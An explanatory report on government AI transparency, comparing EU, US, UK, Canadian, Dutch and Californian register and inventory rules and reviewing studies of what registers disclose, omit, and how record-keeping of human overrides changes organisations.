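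Article 49 requires providers to enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also register their use, and Article 26 forbids them to use one that its provider has not registered. A private bank that buys a credit-scoring system does not have to register its use. Article 71 opens the database to the public, except for a closed section on law enforcement, migration and border control systems that only the authorities can read. Entries cover the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic, but not override rates, and public deployers add summaries of their impact assessments.

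Article 49, as adopted in 2024, also requires a provider to register an Annex III system that it believes is exempt from high-risk classification. This duty gives outsiders a chance to dispute the exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty, so a provider relying on an exemption should check the amended article. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions.

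The public cannot read the logs, but authorities can obtain them from a provider by making a reasoned request. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the part the system played. The deployer, whose decision is in dispute, writes that explanation, and the Act does not entitle the person to check it against the log.

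The omnibus could make override data more useful by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act gave this permission only to providers, and the amendment extends it on the ground that deployers' own actions can introduce bias. An agency could then check whether caseworkers reject "investigate" recommendations more often for one ethnic group than for another. Green recommends this check, which a provider could seldom make without the agency's log.

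### Government inventories in the United States and Britain

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-24-10, which required most US federal agencies to list each of their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum in April 2025 and kept the yearly public inventory. Both memoranda exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory.

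The earlier memorandum had two classes of AI for closer scrutiny, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 merged them into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements, but the agency must track the waivers and publish a summary of them. Neither memorandum requires agencies to record each override, so an agency can comply with the oversight rule without knowing how often its overseers disagree with the system.

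In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* sets out who must publish records of algorithmic tools. The standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, so local councils, which administer housing benefit, do not have to publish records, though a national agency doing the same work would. The mandate is government policy rather than an act of parliament.

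The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, and it does not sort them by risk. "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" in the published records are a short summary and a more detailed account of the same tool. Tier 2 describes how people use the output and review decisions. As with DWP's entry, this account covers the intended process, and the standard does not require a department to count how often staff depart from that process.

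### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal systems that replace or assist an official's judgement in an administrative decision. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a scored questionnaire. One set of questions measures risk, based on factors such as the kind of decision, the people affected and the data, and another set measures the safeguards.

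The department expresses its risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If it has earned at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise the score stands. The final percentage gives the impact level:

| Final score | Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, and brief | A person or the system |
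| 26–50% | II | Moderate, and likely to be reversible | A person or the system |
| 51–75% | III | High, and hard to reverse | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, and irreversible | A person |

In its questions about safeguards, Canada asks departments whether a person can override the system's decisions and whether they have a process for logging overrides. It thus separates the ability to override from the logging of overrides more clearly than the other governments do. Having a logging process earns a department points, but a department without one can still deploy its system. The published assessment shows the public whether a log is supposed to exist, but not what is in it.

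The six sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rules | What must be listed | How risk is tiered | What must be recorded about human decisions | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011 | Models in use, in development or recently retired | By materiality, as the bank judges it | Overrides, their reasons and how they performed | Bank staff and examiners |
| US banks, 2026 | Nothing prescribed; an inventory is "common industry practice" | Exposure and purpose, read with inherent risk | The 2011 passage on overrides has gone | Bank staff and examiners |
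| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Most Annex III systems, and public bodies' use of them | By the use, with exemptions | No override record; system logs for six months | The public for most entries; authorities for logs |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Each AI use, every year | High-impact or not | No override record | The public, for the inventory |
| UK recording standard | Tools that influence public decisions or deal with the public | No tiers | A general description of the human role | The public, subject to exemptions |
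| Canada's directive | An assessment of each decision system | Four levels, from a scored questionnaire | Logging overrides earns points | The public, for the assessment |

### The benefits tool under three sets of rules

The hypothetical benefits agency put its Claim Review Flag in the high tier by multiplying impact by likelihood. Rules elsewhere would classify the same tool on quite different grounds.

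**European Union.** Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act exempts some systems from high-risk status if they only perform a preparatory task, but never if they profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's life. A tool that scores each claimant for signs of fraud almost certainly does this. If it falls under Annex III, it is therefore high-risk, even if it only picks claims for a closer look, rarely fails, and has its output carefully reviewed by caseworkers.

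**United States.** Under M-25-21, a federal agency's use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The memorandum presumes that AI used in decisions about access to government benefits is high-impact, but an agency can rebut this in writing. It could argue that caseworkers make up their own minds and that an investigation is not yet a decision on the claim. An override log, which the agency does not have to keep, would help to test the first argument. If caseworkers followed 98% of the recommendations, most of them within ten seconds, the agency would struggle to argue that the tool had only a minor influence. If they often overrode it after opening the file, its argument would be stronger.

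Suppose an agency's tool earns 58% of the possible risk points, which places it at Level III under Canada's directive. If the agency's safeguards reach the 80% mark, a deduction lowers the score to 49.3% (58 × 0.85), and the tool falls to Level II. A caseworker must make the final decision at Level III, but the directive would allow the tool to decide alone at Level II. Points for logging overrides could bring the agency up to the 80% mark, and so help it qualify to let the tool decide without a caseworker. The agency would have to revise the assessment before removing its caseworkers, and its risk score would probably rise because the questionnaire distinguishes systems that assist officials from systems that replace them.

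## What the published registers contain and omit

Researchers who read published registers entry by entry can learn what governments asked agencies about their AI systems, what the agencies answered, and how the answers changed from year to year, but not how anyone used the systems. An agency may promise human review in its entry and not carry it out, or leave the field blank while its staff check every case. Studies of registers are therefore good evidence of whether records exist and how complete they are, but poor evidence of whether the human decisions behind them were sound.

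Dipto Das, a researcher at Cornell University, is the first author of three of the studies discussed here. Two of them sort entries using a framework that focuses on staff discretion, training and office routine. Others can check the counts against public files, but researchers using a different framework might have identified different gaps.

### What governments ask about

Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a mandatory repository of AI uses, and another ten had one that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

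Das and Guha compared registers by reducing their questions to 23 common fields. Most registers had fields for a description of the system, the type of technology and the stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system were rare. Only the Dutch and US registers had a field for risks, only the French and Dutch for the legal basis, only the French and US for external evaluation, and only the US for appeals. The comparison covers fields, and an agency's answers may include more. For instance, DWP's entry for its advances model gives an appeal route, although Das and Guha found no appeals field in the British register.

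Registers can have two kinds of gap. In a structural omission, the register has no field for a piece of information, while in a reporting omission, the field exists but the agency leaves it blank. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies filled in 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's register had five, all complete. Despite its lower completion rate, a typical US record would still contain eleven or twelve answers (21 × 0.549 ≈ 11.5), compared with five in Argentina's.

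Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, to make government more efficient. The entries contained much about technical capabilities but little about staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain outputs. They conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as decision-making that people can contest.

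Much of this information seems to be missing because the form has no field for it. The fields that the study lists include each system's users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but none concerns training or the power to reject an output, so a department could complete them all without mentioning oversight. Canada collects some of the missing information, including whether departments log overrides, in its impact assessments. These are a separate duty, as Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out, so anyone scrutinising a Canadian system needs both the register entry and the assessment.

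### Following one system through three US inventories

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) follows individual AI uses through the federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Earlier reviewers mostly looked at one year at a time and found poor data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed for a 2023 report cited in the study. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, describes inconsistencies, delays and sometimes errors in the early inventories, and considers the 2024 one generally better.

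The consolidated inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36.

A fivefold rise in entries doesn't mean a fivefold rise in use, because agencies may have become better at reporting and they decide how finely to divide what they report. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, gives two models of the Vivid ultrasound scanner separate entries, which another agency might have listed together as "ultrasound scanners". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) makes a stronger case that adoption has sped up, because it combines the inventories with jobs data and interviews. It also finds that a handful of large agencies account for much of the use. This fits Das and Guha's figures for the inventory, in which five organisations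 contributed 58.2% of the entries.

To compare years, Das and colleagues first had to work out which entries described the same thing. The public file for 2024 had no identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 files used different identifier formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. The researchers began by linking entries from the same agency that had identical or nearly identical titles. They scored the remaining possible pairs on similarity, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the bureau name at 8%. An algorithm then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and Das reviewed those that scored high enough.

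The review was necessary because good and bad matches could have similar scores. Das accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same tool with a score of 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" with a score of 0.48.

The procedure linked 1,332 uses listed in 2024 to entries in 2025. Of these links, 1,162 were based on titles alone or on titles and the bureau's name, so the results depend only modestly on Das's judgement. But about 800 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025. Some of those projects will have ended, while others may have continued under a new name or inside a merged entry. A claimant's lawyer or a journalist trying to trace a single tool would face the same uncertainty.

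*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, 2026) compared the inventory with the notices agencies publish about their systems of personal records and the requests they file before collecting information from the public. According to Das and colleagues, the team had similar trouble tracking systems across the three sources and over time, which it attributed to the lack of lasting identifiers, the uneven level of detail and the yearly reporting cycle. An agency may therefore have disclosed a good deal about a tool without anyone being able to piece the information together.

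### How systems leave the top tier

The top tier was rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in 2024, and high-impact uses in 2025. In 2025 OMB also had a category for uses that it presumed were high-impact but the agency had judged were not. The matched uses moved between tiers as follows.

| Tier in 2024 | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
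|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses in the top tier in 2024, 44 (16%) had left it a year later. Some uses also moved up, so the number of matched uses in the top tier fell only to 249. Agencies may have had good reasons for many of these changes, since OMB had replaced its definitions in the meantime and some earlier ratings may have been too cautious.

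Of the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", 18 came with no explanation, including all of VA's. These agencies broke no rule, because OMB required a written justification only for uses in the presumed category, not for those removed from scrutiny entirely.

OMB's 2025 questions on testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals applied only to high-impact uses already in operation, so agencies did not have to answer them for a use that had left that tier. The Department of Justice (DOJ) described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records, in identical words in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it rated the tool rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it moved the tool to the presumed category, where the question no longer applied, so the missing answer no longer showed as a gap.

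Agencies gave written justifications for 109 of the 110 entries in the presumed category, but these contained only 69 distinct texts. Das and colleagues infer that agencies may often have assessed broad types of use instead of individual ones. That inference is strongest for DOJ, whose 32 entries all used the same sentence, which restated OMB's definition with "does not" in front. The other 77 justifications contained 68 distinct texts, so DOJ accounted for most of the repetition.

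Some entries gave little information even when their wording was original. Several Department of Energy entries stated that the tool was in development and that nobody had yet determined its impact. Customs and Border Protection justified its facial matching at airline check-in on the grounds that travellers could decline it. In another Department of Homeland Security (DHS) entry, the reason given was that staff could use the results only as investigative leads. That reason is relevant, but readers cannot judge whether it holds without knowing how analysts weigh a match before acting on it, which the entry did not explain.

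PATTERN, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, shows how much the tier can depend on who fills in the form. Both of its 2024 entries were classed as rights-impacting. Its two 2025 entries both described the output as a score for the risk of reoffending, but the Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. OMB's tiers apply to uses, so two offices can in principle rate one tool differently. But the Bureau of Prisons holds the prisoners, so its use would presumably affect them more. Similarly, VA's two Vivid scanners were both in the top tier in 2024 and their 2025 entries listed the same output, but VA kept only one of them in that tier.

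### What the entries say about human oversight

In 2024 OMB asked agencies whether a system could take a significant action without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". An auditor or a court could have tested that answer against the logs, though it revealed little about how carefully staff checked each case. OMB dropped the question in 2025, and the later inventory has no equivalent. OMB also dropped a question about whether a system's documentation was available for review within the agency. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries.

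The 2025 inventory added a question about whether operators receive sufficient and regular training. Agencies reported established training for 18.1% of the high-impact uses that required an answer, mostly at DHS and the Social Security Administration. DOJ reported that training was in progress for all its uses, and VA left every answer blank.

Because of those blanks, 18.1% probably understates how many operators have had training. The study's other figures imply that agencies had to answer the training question for about 227 uses, at least 94 of them at VA. Without VA, the share reporting established training rises to 31% or more. Still, most of the other agencies' high-impact systems were in operation before training was fully set up for the people who were supposed to catch errors. None of the entries that reported training explained what operators learn about interpreting or overriding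 an output.

Many agencies described risks in just as little detail. They left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the high-impact uses in operation, 94 of them at VA. DHS wrote that it would use an impact assessment to identify the impacts of a tool for screening job applicants, although the tool was already in use. In many entries, DOJ answered every question about safeguards by stating that the person responsible had relied on the department's governance practices. Some agencies that named a specific error sent it to trained staff to resolve manually. DHS warned that one model for assessing travellers could produce false alarms, missed detections and bias, but did not say who checks a flagged traveller.

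Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies to the register entries, which often name a person authorized to correct the system without establishing that this person is able to. One VA entry became less specific between releases. In 2024, VA compared Nediser, a radiology tool, to a trainee whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews. A year later, the entry said only that the tool always requires a "human in the loop", without identifying the reviewer's profession or what the reviewer checks.

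The order in which people take up cases also influences outcomes, before any final decision. The Social Security Administration uses one model to pick out disability claims that look easy to approve, and others to flag decisions that look likely to be wrong. Staff still make each decision, but the models affect which claims move quickly and which get a second look. Agencies rated almost half of such sorting tools as high-impact, and they did not have to answer the questions on training and appeals for the rest.

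### Answers that appear and disappear

To see whether disclosure had improved, Das and colleagues compared answers only where OMB had required one in both 2023 and 2025. Disclosure improved on several questions. Blank answers about who developed a system fell from about a fifth to under 3%. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4% to 99.3% after OMB replaced free text with a list of options, but the new answers were less specific. "Classical machine learning", for example, is less informative to an expert than the name of a method. Blank answers about demographic variables, such as age or sex, also became less common, but the number of entries that named such a variable fell from 65 to 36.

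Most of the individual changes came from two departments. The table shows three of the questions.

| Question | Uses required to answer in both years | Answers gained | Gained at DOJ | Answers lost | Lost at VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system have security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |

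DOJ began answering questions it had skipped, while VA stopped answering questions it had previously answered. Whether an entry gained or lost information depended more on the department than on the system. The totals alone might misleadingly suggest that federal agencies were becoming more open about data and less settled about security.

In 2024 VA described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as inputs, and stated that the tool did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025 it left all three answers blank, though nothing in the inventory indicates that the tool had changed. DHS also changed its answer on appeals for a tool called Hurricane Score without explanation. It first reported that an appeals process was established,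 then that the law rules one out.

Part of the gap at VA came from timing. The researchers used the files as they stood in April 2026. After a deadline that month, VA completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the others into categories that did not require them. Readers cannot tell from the consolidated file which blanks VA later filled in and which it resolved by reclassifying the use.

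Das and colleagues call the result "palimpsestic accountability", after old manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and reused. Readers of the latest release can't tell whether an answer disappeared because OMB dropped the question, the agency moved the use to another tier, staff left the field blank, or the system itself changed. The study recommends lasting identifiers, a reason for every change of tier, and separate labels for answers that are late, withheld or no longer required.

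Overwritten answers are a bigger problem for a forum than blank fields. An ombudsman who sees a blank can ask the agency to fill it. But someone who reads only the current entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score would not know that VA once listed race as an input, and so would have no reason to ask why that answer was removed.

Some of the most widely used AI has no individual entries. For 2025, OMB moved common commercial products to a separate file, in which each agency reports whether it uses them for tasks such as summarising documents. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot. The file has no questions about the data that staff enter into these products or about who checks the output.

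### Looking for systems that nobody listed

An analysis of a register's entries cannot reveal the systems that agencies left out. The number of entries, like a bare count of overrides, has no denominator, so estimating how complete a register is requires a separate count of the systems.

Das and Guha compared national registers with international lists. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government projects, held 135 British records and the UK's own register held 133, but the researchers could confirm only six systems in common. In the Netherlands they confirmed nine, out of 168 records in the European collection and 1,507 in the national register. The overlap was greater in Norway, with 48 shared systems out of 65 records in the European collection and 179 in the national register. Low overlap suggests that neither list is complete, but it does not prove that agencies broke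 reporting rules. The lists use different definitions of AI and cover different projects, and the researchers may have missed matches where names or languages differed.

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text in public documents. It contrasts this revealed behaviour with the stated adoption found in inventories, which show which uses an agency formally acknowledges better than they show which offices routinely use language models. The paper concedes that inventories are more reliable and detailed. Text detection would also help little with a tool like the benefits agency's, which produces scores rather than prose.

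For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433 that they were using or had used, of which only 5%, about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half their systems, and did not know whether 35% of those in use were working as hoped.

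The 5% figure understates the rate of compliance, but the auditors' published figures are not enough to calculate the true rate. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves about 125 still in use. If all 22 registered systems were among those 125, the register covered about a sixth of them. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government explained that agencies need not register an experiment that has no impact on the public, or a system whose impact is mainly indirect. Many of the unregistered systems still in use may have been internal tools that nobody had to register.

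They also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, since high-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under EU law. This is a reason to examine any claim that an organisation has no high-risk systems. In 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that the tax administration had no high-risk algorithms and 84 in the next category down. Those figures may be correct, but they are not enough to confirm that the algorithms were classified properly.

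Readers can also compare what ministries have published with the ministries' own lists of systems. In July 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2025) reported that it and the asylum ministry had published three high-risk systems and had seven left to publish. By September the register had grown to 1,000 algorithms, from 675 at the start of the year, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025). The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, decided against a legal duty to register for the time being and asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. This test is more useful than further growth, because a larger register can still omit the systems that matter most.

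A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use. The definition includes systems that only assist a human decision, as long as the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The department surveyed 204 agencies for its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

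California's inventory listed no systems despite a 97% response rate, which was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, pointed out that the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used predictive technology to deny 600,000 people unemployment benefits. Only people who already knew about these systems from other sources could tell that the inventory was wrong.

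A year later the count was six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. The six include COMPAS, a tool for assessing prisoners that the corrections department had used for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). KPBS reports that the technology department attributed the change to evaluating the replies more thoroughly and meeting with agencies to question them.

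According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), officials checked the reports by interviewing the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. The interviews led to the removal of seven systems, from six agencies, with the department's agreement. Interviews of this kind can confirm or remove an entry, but they are unlikely to uncover a system at an agency that reported none.

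California published a reason for each removal, whereas US federal agencies published none for 18 of their reclassified uses. Some of California's reasons are informative. For example, the California Science Center confirmed that the automated features of its camera software were switched off. But the Department of Finance said little more than that its tool for analysing bills did not meet the legal definition, and several other agencies used almost the same words.

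The law also leaves out the courts and the University of California. Stocktonia (2026) reports that courts in two counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, and that CalMatters is compiling its own inventory.

For the systems it covers, California's second inventory includes details that legislators and other overseers could use to hold departments to account. For example, prisoners who receive the top score on one risk tool cannot enter certain community re-entry programmes. The corrections department says it cannot change the automated score, so anyone who disputes it must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

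The entry for the department's parole system is one of the few in any register to mention an override log. The software recommends how severely to respond to a parole violation, and agents who choose a different level must identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors. Managers use an "Override/Underride Report" to monitor how closely agents follow the tool and to look for trends. The inventory gives no override rate or sample of the reasons, but legislators now know that the report exists and can ask to see it.

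## Surveys and interviews: what the people who keep and read records say

The override report for California's parole system will not make anyone more accountable unless a legislator asks to see it. To find out whether anyone uses such records, researchers have to ask the intended readers and the staff who keep the records. In the small studies done so far, expert readers generally found registers disappointing, while many people who keep records said the practice had changed how their organisation works.

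### What expert readers made of Dutch registers

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands. Some worked for public organisations that publish registers, and the others belonged to oversight authorities and independent watchdogs, the most likely users. Neither the publishers nor the likely users found the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen also confirmed the common criticism that public organisations choose what to disclose.

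*AI Registers for Public Organizations*, a set of slides by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) from an earlier stage of the project, quotes some of the interviewees. One recalled that registers were originally meant to let citizens check that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The goal had since become transparency in general, and the interviewee could no longer say what information would achieve it. Readers also wanted different things. One found it useful just to know whether algorithms were running, to track risks. Another wanted to know how an organisation maintained a system, what checks it had built in and when it planned to stop using it. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Nieuwenhuizen later concluded in a doctoral thesis that no single set of information can serve every audience.

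The article is in a 2024 journal issue, though the university's repository dates it January 2025. Nieuwenhuizen had completed twenty of the interviews by October 2023, less than a year after the national register opened, so these interviewees were judging an early version.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in one Dutch city's register. The study examined the entry for Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises a caseworker, who makes the decision. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two members of a municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a large diagram of the system, adding what the entry left out and marking what it did not explain.

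A claimant could learn from the entry which data Avola uses, which laws it applies, how to complain and how to request more information. The entry also stated that the city had assessed the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but did not give the findings. Participants could not tell who had taken part in the assessments or whether these covered the version in use.

The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations in it, but the answer to the form's question about how the city measured Avola's errors was that these were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Anyone who saw only "yes" beside the assessment in the register would probably have assumed that somebody had counted the errors.

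The study included no claimants, so it is better evidence of what specialists can find out than of what a claimant would understand. Even the specialists struggled with practical points. An ombudsman employee could not tell which department handled information requests, and the civil society staff expected ordinary citizens to find such a request difficult. The specialists also could not tell from the entry what would happen to a complaint. The researchers learned from an interview that it would go to the caseworker responsible for the case, which a claimant would want to know before complaining.

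One of the ombudsman's staff said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". This participant explained that ombudsmen care more about how a decision affected someone than about how the system works. A fuller entry would therefore still lack the information they most need, the details of the individual case. Dutch municipal ombudsmen can obtain those details because the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. Campaigners have no such power and depend more on what the city publishes.

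### Who uses registers, and for what

Some people do find registers useful, though often for purposes other than scrutiny. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), written for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, examines a university's register of Chilean government algorithms, the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch and the UK's register. Arriagada and Garrido interviewed one person who ran each register and six others who had contributed to one or used it. The users they identified were mainly researchers and public officials, with some journalists and university teachers.

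Researchers typically used an entry as a starting point and then contacted the people behind the system. A member of the Chilean team said the register could also help hold the government to account, because people who know that a system exists can use the country's transparency law to request details and then challenge a decision. An entry is useful for this purpose even if it has little detail. In 2021 the Chilean team and the national transparency council used information requests to identify 90 systems, only 11 of which had any public information.

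Officials more often wanted ideas for their own services. A woman from one Chilean hospital, for instance, contacted the team about a system another hospital had adopted. The interviewee from Public Sector Tech Watch said it aimed to promote new technology, not to make algorithms transparent. High visitor numbers would therefore not show that anyone was scrutinising the systems, and the British team had no visitor numbers. Arriagada and Garrido found little evidence of who read the UK records or why.

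The British team considers its records "communications products" and expects departments to approve them much as they would a press release. That typically involves press officers, lawyers, policy staff and senior officials. This may catch mistakes, but it also gives several people a chance to remove anything embarrassing. In Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, staff said that departments did not send in records immediately, even with ministers' backing. The team had to work through them in phases.

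In research for the UK standard, members of the public said they liked knowing the information was available, even if they did not want to read it. They expected experts to read it for them and raise the alarm if something looked wrong. Their confidence therefore depends on experts reading the records and finding enough in them to spot a problem. The Dutch interviews give reason to doubt that the records contain enough, at least for the registers discussed there. The interviews also weaken Floridi's argument that the mere possibility of being watched improves officials' behaviour, since officials have less to fear from a watcher who cannot learn much.

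An academic who relied on Public Sector Tech Watch discovered during fieldwork that one of the listed projects, at Italy's anti-corruption authority, had never gone beyond a pilot. The academic had trusted the register because an official institution ran it, and became more cautious afterwards. Arriagada and Garrido conducted only nine interviews, so they cannot say how common such errors are. They also studied the UK register when it held nine records, and its readership may have changed since then.

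### A "meaningful box-ticking exercise"

Nieuwenhuizen nevertheless concludes that registers are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The exercise is box-ticking because the intended readers can do little with the published entries. It can still be meaningful because of what staff have to do before they can complete an entry. In their summary of the finding in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) write that registration makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks.

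Suppose the benefits agency's director has to confirm the register's statement about yearly error checks by age group. The director asks the developers for the latest results and learns that nobody has checked version 3.2. If the director then orders the check, the register has improved the agency's practice before anyone outside the agency reads it.

Nieuwenhuizen calls this a potential disciplining effect. An interviewee quoted in the slides predicted that the effect public scrutiny has on civil servants "would also apply to algorithms". A few sources report actual changes. An employee of the Dutch consumer and markets regulator told NL Digital Government, a government website, that the national register had prompted the regulator to update and expand its internal one. Arriagada and Garrido report that developers often discovered ethical problems in their tools, such as biases, when questioned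 for a register. These accounts are plausible, but they come mostly from people with an interest in presenting registers as worthwhile. A count of the systems that organisations corrected or dropped while preparing their entries would be stronger evidence.

The effect probably depends on when staff answer the questions. Van Vliet interviewed staff at six Dutch public organisations and found that some saw the register as a governance mechanism, while others saw it as "just an endpoint". Staff who fill in an entry at the end of a project may discover a missing legal basis only after the organisation has paid for the system and trained people to use it. One interviewee also warned that organisations wanted a register without providing the means to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture".

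Even a strong disciplining effect would not by itself be accountability in Bovens's sense, because the director in the example corrected a fault without having to explain it to anyone who could pass judgement. The correction may be better for claimants than a critical report two years later, but it depends on the director choosing to act.

### How keeping records changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues look at these internal effects across many kinds of organisation. They extend Agre's theory that people adapt their work to the computers that track it, and use the term "accountability capture" for the changes that follow when an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for accountability. The process has five steps, which in the benefits agency might go as follows:

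1. **Analysis.** The agency studies how caseworkers handle claims and identifies the parts it could record, such as the recommendation, the decision and the reason.
2. **Articulation.** It specifies how the parts fit together. Each recommendation must lead to one decision, for example, and each override must have a reason.
3. **Imposition.** It gets caseworkers to follow this pattern, through instructions or through software that will not close a claim until they have entered a decision.
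4. **Instrumentation.** It starts recording, and caseworkers begin to work with the log in mind.
5. **Elaboration.** Managers analyse the log, combine it with other records and revise the rules.

The last two steps can repeat. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of employers recording when staff swipe their badges to enter the office. Some employees responded by "coffee badging", or swiping in briefly and then leaving, so Amazon required visits of at least two hours. At the benefits agency, caseworkers might paste the same sentence into every reason field until managers banned duplicates, and then start varying the wording. The log would look better after each round even though the decisions hadn't improved.

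To see whether such effects occur in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. The table shows some of the answers.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
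| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping produced changes in the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it | 23% |
| An outside organisation had queried or challenged the records | 11% |

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. Their examples included better compliance, and one said colleagues had become "more serious" about documenting relevant information. Others described staff who became depressed or less active in their work, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling".

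In 11% of organisations, records had drawn a query or challenge from outside, for example from a client or a regulator. This is the figure most relevant to accountability. Nearly eight times as many organisations recorded information automatically, and many more than 11% used their records to monitor staff. If this pattern holds more widely, records mainly help managers hold employees to account, and outsiders much less often use them to question the organisation. That would make Elish's worry that blame falls on the nearest operator more pressing.

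These percentages are rough. Chappidi and colleagues found their respondents on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, by screening 400 people with experience in software development. Most of the final 100 had five years' experience or less, and nobody checked what they said about their employers. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 23% could be off by about eight percentage points either way, and people recruited from one website may differ from other practitioners in unknown ways. The questions also left room for interpretation. At least one respondent must have reported pushback without reporting any change in employees' behaviour, since 23 reported pushback and only 22 reported a change.

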